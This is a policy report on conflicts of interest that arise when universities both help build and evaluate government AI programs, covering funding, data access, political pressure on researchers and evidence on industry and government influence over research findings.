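# Conflicts of interest when universities both partner with and police government AI programs

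## The two roles of universities in government AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up disability claims, screen travelers at the border and rank reports of child neglect by risk. They also fund AI research and buy AI products from companies. In this report, a government AI program is any effort in which a public body funds, builds, buys or uses an AI system. US federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the previous year's figure, according to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), an article on how existing law could make agencies test such systems. The agencies labeled more than a tenth of those uses as affecting people's rights or safety.

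Universities help governments run AI programs. Governments and the public also look to universities to judge whether those programs work and are fair. A university that does both has conflicts of interest that a researcher's personal honesty does not remove.

### Partnering and policing

The simplest form of partnership is a grant. *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026) reports that British public funders put £11.5 million into METIUS, a research consortium that is using AI to summarize evidence for policy makers. The US equivalent, the Genesis Mission, is far more ambitious. It joins 15 federal agencies with industry, academia and the national laboratories, according to the government's page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Another form of partnership is a data agreement, which gives researchers records they could not get otherwise. For example, a labor department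 might let a team of economists read its unemployment claims under a contract that limits what they may copy and print. In joint development, academics build the tool itself, as they did with the risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen calls about child neglect. Some professors also advise government, either on a department's expert panel or in a temporary post inside an agency.

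Policing also takes several forms. An evaluation measures whether a system does its job, for instance through a trial in which only half the caseworkers see a risk score. An audit compares conduct with a rule, as Stanford researchers did in January 2025 when they published an assessment of how federal agencies were carrying out orders on AI leadership and compliance. In an ethics review, a university board decides whether a project should go ahead, and it may refuse to let a team link welfare records to police files. Researchers can also criticize government programs publicly without anyone's permission. Stanford RegLab, a university lab that works with agencies on AI, has written that the "Department of Government Efficiency", the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, "seeks to dismantle the civil service through mass layoffs and rapid AI deployment".

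The same people can fill both roles. Alongside its brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, lists an AI tool that searches statutes for governments such as the San Francisco City Attorney's office, the January 2025 assessment of federal agencies, and a November 2026 blueprint for how agencies should evaluate AI. Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab and is the first author of *The Law of Evaluation*, is an author of all three. He built a tool for a city and assessed federal agencies, so he was not evaluating his own client, and the list is not evidence that either job influenced the other. But there may be few experts on government AI who have never worked with a government.

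### What counts as a conflict of interest

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of the branch of AI that deals with language, takes its definition of a conflict of interest from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and they have an interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of judgment in that relationship". The interest can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make the person's judgment less reliable than normal, so it need not be financial.

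*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, a paper on research ethics, points out that every scientist has training, favorite topics and a career to look after, and that these interests are distinct from conflicts of interest. One test for a conflict is whether other people rely on the scientist's decisions. So a lab that builds a fraud detector for a state but never offers a judgment on it has an interest in the detector without a conflict as an evaluator. The conflict begins when the legislature asks the same lab whether the detector works.

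A conflict of interest can exist without misconduct. Bosten and Kleinberg labeled 27.65% of 58,687 papers as carrying a conflict because at least one author had a company affiliation, but they state that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) likewise defines a conflict as a risk of undue influence and describes conflict rules as a way to prevent compromised decisions rather than correct them afterward. An accusation of bias requires proof that someone's judgment was compromised, but a conflict exists from the day the person signs the contract.

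A conflict of interest can be individual, involving one researcher, or institutional, involving the whole university. COGR, an association of US research universities, gives consulting for an outside company as an example of an individual conflict, and owning part of a start-up or earning license fees as examples of institutional ones. In government AI, a professor who hopes for another contract from a state agency has an individual conflict when she evaluates that agency's software. If her university's president is negotiating with the state for a computing center, the university has an institutional conflict, which can affect even those of her colleagues who have never met a state official.

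Institutional conflicts are harder to handle than individual ones because, as the Institute of Medicine explains, it is harder to find a disinterested reviewer. A professor usually has superiors who gain nothing from her conflict and can review it, but the senior officers who would review a university's conflict may owe their own reputation and tenure to the money involved. Often no single office knows about all the university's ties. In a survey of US medical colleges that the Institute of Medicine cites, only 38% of respondents had a policy covering the institution's own financial interests.

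Most thinking about conflicts of interest developed around companies and fits governments badly. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, which draws its lessons from tobacco, locates the problem in the clash between public bodies that guard the public good and corporations that maximize profit. This treats public agencies as the party in need of protection, but an agency that has bought an algorithm and announced it to the press has an interest in hearing that it works. US rules on health research have the same gap. An older version, in the Office of Research Integrity's *Code of Federal Regulations* extract, excludes income from advisory committees of public bodies from the definition of a "significant financial interest". The later wording, in a copy from the University of Kentucky, still exempts committee work for federal, state and local agencies. A professor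 could be paid to advise an agency, then evaluate that agency's system, and have nothing to declare under this rule.

Government partnerships need a broader definition of conflict of interest, and such definitions exist. *More Patients or Healthier Populations*, a paper on health systems, counts political and ideological gain among the interests that can distort a decision. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* adds that the benefit at stake may be avoiding a harm, which fits a university afraid of losing a grant.

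### Four levers

A partner can influence an evaluator in four ways: through money, access, permission to publish and a shared stake in the product. The sections below discuss them in that order.

An agency that may fund a lab's next project can influence the current evaluation before it starts, because the researchers can work out without being told which questions would make renewal awkward. Financial pressure can also be indirect. In Britain, the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality, directly affects universities' recurrent income. In its 2029 round, a quarter of the assessment will go to "engagement and impact", including how researchers build relationships with policy makers. McAlary and colleagues regard the framework as a significant incentive for policy work. That incentive is probably good for policy, but it also gives universities a financial reason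 to stay on friendly terms with the departments they study.

Evaluators can examine only what they have access to. The data holder, meaning the agency or company whose permission a researcher needs, can refuse access or attach conditions. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up that offered a law school one of the first academic licenses for its product, under a contract that barred the school from any "test or review" of the system. The school had AI governance experts on its faculty and a standing AI committee, yet it got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been boilerplate that the vendor put in every contract, which would still be worrying.

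A contract may let a funder or data holder read a paper before it is published, and sometimes change it or hold it back. Because this review comes at the end of a project, a refusal leaves researchers unable to publish work they have already done.

A shared stake can create a conflict of interest even if the partner does nothing. People who helped build a tool want it to succeed, and they can choose how to define success. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its Automated Targeting System, software that picks out travelers and cargo for inspection, beat its target on every measure. Those measures included uptime, the number of shipment exams and the value of narcotics captured, but Ho and colleagues found no measure of accuracy or false alarms. The department was evaluating its own software, but a university that co-wrote the software would face the same temptation to choose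 favorable measures.

A structural safeguard changes who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who grants access or who decides on publication. For example, a court can appoint its own expert. A researcher's promise to be objective, even if sincere, is not a structural safeguard because the partner keeps all the powers it had before.

### Why ask universities at all

The case for using universities despite the trouble their double role causes rests on their expertise, on tenure, which makes it hard to fire a professor for an unpopular result, and on a professional duty to publish. McAlary and colleagues argue that no government can generate all the expertise it needs on its own. Stanford HAI goes further and urges governments to keep investing in public-sector AI with universities at the forefront because, it argues, academics pursue knowledge and companies pursue profit. As a university institute,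 Stanford HAI has an obvious interest in recommending public money for university research, though that doesn't make its recommendation wrong.

The better argument is that the alternatives have dependencies too. Agencies can evaluate themselves, and US guidance requires an independent reviewer for high-impact AI, but that reviewer works inside the agency. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affected people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 does not contain the term "AI". Companies can test their own products, but they have an incentive to report good results. Nonprofit evaluators depend on grants. Ho and colleagues hold up MDRC as a model because it has run trials of social programs since the 1970s, but it began with money from the Ford Foundation and federal agencies. A specialist unit within government can do excellent work and still be shut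 down. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team that ran more than 120 evaluations from 2015 on, partly with academics on loan, no longer exists.

A recent case is the US government's own center for testing AI models, which began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name uses President Trump's preferred term for the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 announced his order to replace "artificial intelligence". CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

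On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage the center.

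Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. The critics describe a conflict of interest in the Davis and Stark sense, because the public relies on the center's judgment and its staff now have a reason to care how the president's office will react to a result. This does not prove that anyone has distorted a result.

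The center has stopped publishing reports on what leading AI models can do, but the reason is less certain. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts that the administration had told the center to stop. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November publication had not resumed. The center has also lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired. A tenured professor with the same test results could have published them and kept her job. But she might never have had the results, because the center's access rested on voluntary agreements with the companies, and most professors have no such agreement.

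### What outsiders cannot see

One serious argument for partnership is that people who stay outside government often cannot judge its programs well. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It examines benchmarks for AI agents, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The paper draws on public administration research to set out criteria for these benchmarks: they should follow a process, be realistic, be specific to the public sector and report the measures that public bodies care about. A search of more than 1,300 benchmark papers found no benchmark that met all the criteria. A language model did much of the sorting, and experts validated the method. The criteria are strict and the paper's own, but the result is what one would expect if most people who write benchmarks have never done government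 work such as processing benefit claims.

Using an AI system can change how people assess it. In a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, people tried out AI applications while expert annotators scored the results separately. For one application, users rated the risk of invalid output at 5.00 out of 10, while the annotators rated it at 3.58. For another, the annotators rated the risk higher, at 3.52 against the users' 2.24, so neither group's ratings could have substituted for the other's.

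Ho and colleagues compare the usual ways of checking an AI system, including benchmarks, audits, impact assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). None of these can establish whether using the system made outcomes better or worse. That requires a control group of caseworkers or claims that go without the tool, which only the agency can arrange. The most informative evaluations therefore depend most on the agency's cooperation.

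The access that gives evaluators their knowledge of an agency's AI programs also gives the agency leverage over them. Bosten and Kleinberg make a similar point about companies, arguing that language researchers' growing need for corporate data and computing power makes universities vulnerable. Denying all evaluators close access would remove the conflict, but it would also remove much of their knowledge. The terms of that access can still be negotiated.

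### When a safeguard counts as working

Many people have proposed such terms, but a sensible proposal may have no effect. The evidence that a safeguard works is strong if the safeguard changed what evaluators reported. Showing this requires comparing evaluators who had the safeguard with similar evaluators who did not, or comparing the same evaluators before and after it was introduced. Ideally, someone also checks the reports against an independent measurement, because a safeguard could make evaluators harsher without making them more accurate.

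The evidence is moderate if a body that uses the safeguard has issued findings its partner did not want and has survived. This evidence is weaker because there is no comparison case. The body may have had brave leaders or a patron in the legislature, and might have published the same findings without the safeguard. Bodies that survived are also easier to find than those that closed. Everything else counts as a proposal, including rules that many universities have adopted but nobody has tested. Many safeguards are in this group. When the Institute of Medicine looked in 2009 for systematic research on what institutional conflict-of-interest policies achieve, it found none.

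## How government funding and political pressure affect university researchers

A government that pays for research can influence it by choosing which topics and researchers to fund, pressing researchers to change their findings, and deciding whether to renew or end the grant. Researchers know this when they write proposals, so some of this influence occurs without any official intervening.

Few studies have measured this influence in AI research. Better evidence comes from public health, where governments also pay academics to test programs that ministers have already announced. In *How governments influence public health research*, Senior, Teimouri and colleagues (2025) screened 6,890 documents, found only 17 that described governments influencing academic work in the field, and identified 126 modes of influence in them. Direct influence is action on the research itself, such as delaying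 publication. Indirect influence affects the research at second hand, as when an official threatens the loss of a contract. Subtle influence is something researchers may not notice, such as a general sense that jobs are insecure. Eleven documents described direct influence, 14 indirect and four subtle.

Most of the documents reported harm, but five reported benefits. In New South Wales, for example, officials helped set priorities for research on sexually transmitted infections, which made the results more likely to influence policy. The seventeen documents are too few to show how often any of this happens. Most came from Britain or Australia, and people are probably more likely to write about a dispute with a ministry than about an uneventful contract. None dealt with local government, which runs programs like the child-neglect score in Allegheny County.

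### Choosing the topics

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to address questions or report results that suit the sponsor. Its least noticeable part is its influence on which topics researchers choose. One study in the review by Senior and colleagues found that the Australian government's demand for evidence on childhood obesity may have narrowed research to certain subjects and methods. Another suggested that researchers who spend time with policy makers may unknowingly start proposing projects that the policy makers like.

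The Genesis Mission, the US effort to speed up science with AI, now steers academic topics on a much larger scale. Its first-year cohort has 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Twelve of them, announced on October 8, share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. Universities lead at least six of the twelve, including MIT (particle physics), Harvard (quantum computing) and the University of Washington (enzyme design). According to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026), the participating agencies have together committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support.

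These projects use AI to study fusion or enzymes, and few of the people on them will evaluate a government AI program, so the conflict of interest is mostly the university's. A university that has a $13 million award and hopes for another has a reason to avoid disputes with the department, and it might prefer that its law professors avoid them too.

Officials and critics disagree about whether Genesis takes money from other research. The department put over $250 million from its own budget into the research awards, the American Institute of Physics reported in July. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a company blog post and a weak source, argues that this money comes out of the Office of Science's existing budget and displaces other grants. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis,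 "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds. Congress has not settled the matter. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, Wilkinson reports, and a Senate draft offers about $468 million for work related to Genesis. If the science budget does not grow, money for Genesis must leave less for something else, but that would not prove that Gil's office took it from particular grants.

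The accounting may not matter much to a researcher choosing a topic. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. When funding for AI grows while the total shrinks, a chemist has an obvious reason to include AI in the next proposal.

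Funders also choose topics within AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave $20 million to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), whose partners are the University of Maryland, George Washington University and Morgan State University, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Academic Partnership Among NSF Priorities in AI Development Programs*. An NSF official said that the partnership would bring more people into AI research and inform the public about how the government analyzes AI systems. NIST does a good deal of that analysis, so TRAILS is by design both funded by NIST and expected to inform the public about NIST's work. If TRAILS researchers decided that NIST's methods were poor, they would have to criticize one of their own funders in public. Both agencies answer to the same president,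 so having two funders may not make the researchers much safer than having one.

In early 2025, NIST gave new instructions to scientists who partnered with its AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. Citing *Wired*, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST asked partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" and removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in what models produce. The EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, which carries the *Wired* story, says NIST also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content and labeling synthetic content. *Trump's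 US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the president's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

Researchers can tell from the list of expected skills which work NIST wants, though the list does not forbid anyone to study fairness. It is also hard to know how much the partnership mattered. FedScoop, a government technology news site, noted in 2026 that the consortium's activities had been unclear since its launch in 2024.

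In May 2026 NIST changed the name and focus of its AI consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organizations, and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The renamed NIST AI Consortium concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and one of its aims is to promote the use of AI developed in the United States. A university that signs therefore helps measure AI as part of a group that also promotes American AI. One of the six task groups still has "bias" in its name, but bias is not among its listed subjects, which are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

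### Selecting the researchers

US science agencies mostly choose grantees through peer review, in which outside scientists judge the applications. This limits how far an administration can reward its friends. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has proposed a 412-page set of rules on federal grants that would change this system. The Planetary Society's *When science answers to politics* says the rules would move grant selection from peer review to political review. The society campaigns for space science, which depends on such grants, so this is an opponent's interpretation. If it is right, an official who disliked a lab's last report could reject the lab's next application without the agreement of any scientific reviewers.

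Some members of Congress suspect that the White House already influences grant selection. At a hearing in July 2026, Democrats on the House science committee asked about redirected NSF money, slow grantmaking and alleged coordination with the White House. Kratsios denied that the White House influenced NSF's grant decisions, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026). The allegation and denial alone do not establish whether it did. But NSF and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, have removed references to the dangers of political interference from their policy documents, according to a notice that the American Institute of Physics ran beside McKenzie (2026), *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*, so researchers who want to complain of interference now have less to cite.

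Governments also choose the advisers who help decide what a department studies. McKenzie reports that the Department of Energy has replaced the six committees that advised its Office of Science with one. The Environmental Protection Agency once barred scientists who held its grants from serving on its advisory panels.

### Pressing for changes to findings

The most direct evidence about findings comes from a survey of people who had run trials of health programs. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) searched Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence, for trials of efforts to improve nutrition, physical activity or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. They found 208 eligible trials in 42 reviews and heard from an author of 104 of them. About a third of the trials came from North America and another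 third from Europe.

The survey covered seven things a funder might have done while the researchers were trying to report that one trial. Respondents could answer "not at all", "a little" or "substantially", and McCrabb and colleagues counted either of the last two as a suppression event.

| What the funder did | Researchers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish because the results looked unfavorable | 9 |
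| Asked them to alter conclusions to suit its interests | 6 |
| Delayed reporting until a more favorable time, such as after an election | 5 |
| Tried to discredit members of the research team | 4 |
| Asked them to leave out unfavorable findings | 3 |
| Discouraged them from presenting results to interested groups | 3 |
| Demanded changes to methods or analysis that would favor its interests | 2 |

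Of the 98 people who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one suppression event. McCrabb and colleagues then looked for what predicted suppression. They distinguished dedicated research agencies, whose only job is to fund medical and health research, from other government agencies such as ministries and local councils, which often run the programs being tested. Nine of the researchers funded by other government agencies (28%) reported an event, compared with five of those funded by a research agency (19%). Nobody funded by a company or a charity reported one.

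The difference between the two kinds of agency is consistent with the idea that a stake in the program leads to pressure, but the survey was too small to confirm it. After adjustment for the trial's topic, location and age, the odds of suppression were 2.2 times as high with an ordinary agency as with a research agency. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 12, so the data are compatible with a large effect in that direction, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. The trial's topic, region and age did not clearly predict suppression, nor did whether the country was a full democracy. The survey found no suppression in trials funded only by companies, but there were too few of these trials for that result to be reassuring.

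McCrabb and colleagues consider the 18% rate of reported suppression an underestimate. They found researchers through published papers, so a researcher whose trial a funder had blocked completely would have been missing from the sample. Some respondents may also have been afraid to report pressure, even in confidence. These are good reasons, but other problems could have inflated the figure. Researchers with a grievance may be keener to answer a survey about funders. The survey did not establish what "reluctance" meant, so an official who complained but allowed publication could count the same as one who tried to stop it. It also did not ask funders for their side, and some might have said that the conclusions were wrong. The rate would be 9% if no nonrespondents had experienced suppression and 59% if all of them had.

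Earlier surveys found similar rates, although they covered several years of work rather than one trial. McCrabb and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which 21% of Australian public health researchers said that a government funder had suppressed their work in the previous five and a half years. In a 2015 survey of Canadian federal scientists, 24% said that someone had asked them to exclude findings from a report. A substantial minority of researchers who test public programs seem to face this kind of pressure.

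Political pressure can harm policy even when the research is eventually published. A British inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former judge, concluded that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed the publication of key findings, so Parliament made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without them.

Pressure does not always corrupt the research. Senior and colleagues summarize a 2014 British survey of academics who evaluated policies under contract, in which officials got the kind of report they wanted while the researchers kept their integrity. An evaluator might, for example, move a bad result to a later chapter without falsifying anything. The review also describes global health researchers who fell out with a government-linked body over findings on sexual health. Their own university's research integrity office investigated them, stopped them from attending a conference and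 halted their publications. The case shows why institutional conflicts matter, since the university was meant to protect the researchers from the funder.

### Ending the grant

A government funder that cannot change researchers' findings can still stop funding their work. Until recently, researchers mostly worried that their grants would not be renewed, but in 2025 the US government began canceling grants mid-project on a large scale.

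In March 2025 the Trump administration canceled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, citing the university's handling of antisemitism. In April it froze about $2.2 billion in funding for Harvard after the university rejected a list of demands that extended to hiring and admissions. The same month, the National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the work could be used to infringe on Americans' speech, and it canceled grants on misinformation and on diversity. Columbia agreed in July to pay more than $200 million in a settlement that restored most of its funding.

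The courts have given universities partial protection. In September 2025 Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the government had violated Harvard's First Amendment rights by retaliating against it, and she struck down the funding freeze. The government appealed. A month earlier the Supreme Court had sided with the government 5–4, holding that researchers who want to recover canceled grant money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally does not order an agency to restart a project, so a lab could win its case long after its staff had left.

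In October 2026, Harvard was among the winners of the Genesis awards, given by the same administration that had frozen its grants 18 months earlier. The award suggests that suing the government does not shut a university out of every program, but it also gives Harvard something new to lose.

The Department of Energy, which runs Genesis, admitted in July 2026 that OMB had canceled its grants "solely" to punish the president's political opponents, according to *The Energy Department admits the OMB canceled grants* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. This is different from punishing researchers for their results, but scientists who apply to Genesis now know that the White House has canceled the department's grants for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

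### What researchers change in advance

Most researchers will never lose a grant for political reasons. Political pressure may have a larger effect on people who see others lose theirs, and the best study of that group comes from an earlier controversy.

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed defunding five NIH grants, four of them on sexual behavior. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. In October a congressional staff member accidentally sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, many of them on sex, drug use and HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed every grant on it, found them all scientifically sound and continued to fund them. The researchers therefore faced public criticism from politicians but kept their funding, so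 the episode is a useful test of how criticism alone affects researchers.

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later, then sent a survey to all 162. Eighty-two (51%) replied, and 51% of those said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their NIH applications. One replaced "sex workers" with "women at risk". The researchers said that NIH project officers often recommended such edits.

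Many regarded the new wording as cosmetic, but about a quarter (24%) also changed or dropped studies. About 7% reframed studies to make them less sensitive. One researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to the sexual health of married heterosexual couples. Another 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, and one of them left academic research.

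Kempner concludes that the researchers censored themselves to stay fundable, and few seem to have done so out of despair. Only a third thought the controversy had made them less likely to get NIH money, and all but eight had already applied for another NIH grant. A quarter said they were now more likely to look for money elsewhere, but in interviews they explained that only federal grants could support the large projects they wanted to do. About 10% were proud to be on the list and called it an honor or a motivation, but they censored themselves too.

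Tenure, seniority, discipline and gender made no obvious difference, although a sample of 82 could easily be too small to show a moderate effect. The tenure result fits poorly with the usual argument for relying on universities, which treats tenure as the main protection. Tenure secures a professor's salary but not the money for her assistants, data or next trial.

Kempner's study had no comparison group of similar researchers whose names never appeared on a list. All scientists shape proposals to please funders, so she could not tell how many of the changes people would have made anyway. The answers also depend on memory, and only half the group replied. The people most upset may have been the most willing to do so. Even so, half the respondents said they changed their wording because of a specific event and described which words they cut, so it is hard to believe that the event had no effect.

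### Effects on criticism of AI

NIST removed fairness and safety from its list of expected skills, NSF canceled grants on misinformation, and the White House canceled grants for political reasons. These documented changes in what the government wants and is willing to do could discourage academics from criticizing government AI. They do not by themselves show that researchers have criticized it less, or more gently.

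Some researchers did speak up. Genevieve Smith, who runs the Responsible AI Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley's AI lab, published a criticism of the NIST instructions soon after they became known, calling them short-sighted. She described her own research, which found that ChatGPT's responses to varieties of English other than standard American and British were 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content. On March 21, 2025, researchers released a joint statement affirming a scientific consensus that AI can worsen bias and discrimination. Stanford RegLab, which works with agencies, was blunt about the administration's cuts to the civil service.

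But researchers who speak up are the easiest to count. The health researchers Kempner studied mostly removed a word or dropped a study, changes no outsider would have noticed, and even the proudest of them did so. If the same thing is happening in AI, researchers are leaving fairness out of their grant applications and not proposing some audits. Someone could test this by comparing NSF proposals from before and after 2025, or by checking whether labs that depend on federal grants have moved away from studying government AI faster than labs with other income. Until someone does, an effect on AI criticism is a reasonable inference from health research, but its size is unknown.

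### Whether peer-reviewed grants protect independence

Defenders of public research funding can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that most academic money comes as peer-reviewed grants rather than contracts. A government department that commissions an evaluation sets the question, picks the team and often keeps a right to approve the report. With an ordinary grant, the researcher proposes the question, scientists choose the winners and nobody in government has to approve the paper. On this view, the stories of suppression mostly involve contracts, and the remedy is to use more grants.

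The surveys tend to support the defenders. In McCrabb and colleagues' sample, suppression was less common when a research agency funded the work (19%) than when another government agency did (28%), though chance could explain the gap. University employees also seem to face less suppression. In an Australian survey of ecologists and conservation scientists that McCrabb and colleagues cite, 5% of university respondents reported suppression, compared with 34% of government respondents. This difference is a reason to prefer a university evaluator to an agency's own staff.

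However, 19% is still a lot for agencies whose only purpose is to fund research. The review by Senior and colleagues also found government influence outside commissioned work. Only four of its 17 documents specified commissioned research, while six described other government arrangements, such as research council funding. The researchers in Kempner's survey had about as much protection as peer review can give, because NIH defended every grant on scientific grounds and none lost its funding. They still censored themselves because they were thinking about their next application. Peer review can stop a politician from rewriting a paper or killing a sound proposal, but it cannot make researchers submit proposals they expect to cause trouble.

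Grants probably protect findings better than contracts do, but they protect the choice of topic much less. Protecting findings is valuable for government AI because an evaluator with a grant can publish an unfavorable result that a contractor might have to negotiate over. That protection depends on officials leaving grants in place after scientists have approved them, and in 2025 NIH and NSF canceled grants that had already passed peer review.

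## How company money enters public AI research

Governments buy AI from some of the same companies that pay for university research, so a professor who takes no money from a government agency may still depend on the company that sold the agency its software. Amazon's cloud division, for example, provides services across the US federal government, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research*. Amazon has co-funded federal grants for research on whether AI is fair. A bad evaluation can hurt the supplier more than the agency, because the supplier may be selling the same product to many other governments.

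In 2019 Amazon was in a dispute with two academics over Rekognition, its face recognition software. Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab had found that Rekognition was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's products at identifying the gender of women and darker-skinned people, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. Amazon objected to their methods and said they had not tested a more recent version. Buolamwini replied that Amazon's claims to be free of bias were based on its own internal evaluations.

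Police forces use face recognition, so studies like this one help to oversee government AI. A researcher with no ties to any police force could still have had a reason to leave the study to someone else if they hoped for a grant from Amazon. A conflict-of-interest form that covered only ties to the government agency would not reveal this.

### The funding effect in medicine

Nobody seems to have measured how much company money changes evaluations of government AI. The best measurements of the funding effect come from medicine, where researchers disclose who paid for most trials and run many trials on similar questions, so the results can be compared.

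Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, draws on 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers).

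Cochrane rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to settle the question. The review's searches stopped in 2015, and Cochrane's website still carried the 2017 version in August 2026.

Sponsored and independent studies were similar in how they randomized patients and followed them up, and sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. Cochrane concludes that standard quality checks do not detect this industry bias. Part of the gap could be innocent, since companies presumably fund trials of drugs they expect to work. But that would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

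Adding other funders may slightly reduce bias in company-funded research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with company funding. Results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they co-funded. That is still a high rate, and the co-funders may not have caused the difference, because companies may choose to fund trials of their most promising drugs alone.

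### How sponsors get favorable results

Sponsors can influence which questions researchers ask, how they design and report studies, and whether the results get published. Medical Xpress (2017), reporting on the Cochrane review, lists similar effects, from the framing of questions to "spin" in the conclusions. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies already influence research in all of these ways.

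A company can influence which questions get studied without asking anyone to be dishonest, by funding scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaving them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection" and note that these scientists may later become editors and reviewers because the money helped their careers. A company that picks sympathetic researchers has less to suppress, which might help explain why none of the few researchers with only company funding in the survey of health trials reported suppression. Companies can also fund good research on causes of a problem other than their own products. Coca-Cola funds studies of the link between sedentary lifestyles and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels that discourage users from sharing falsehoods, which draws attention away from the design of the platform and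 toward its users. A company that sells risk scores to child-welfare agencies could likewise fund research on how caseworkers misread the scores, when the more important question is whether the scores are accurate.

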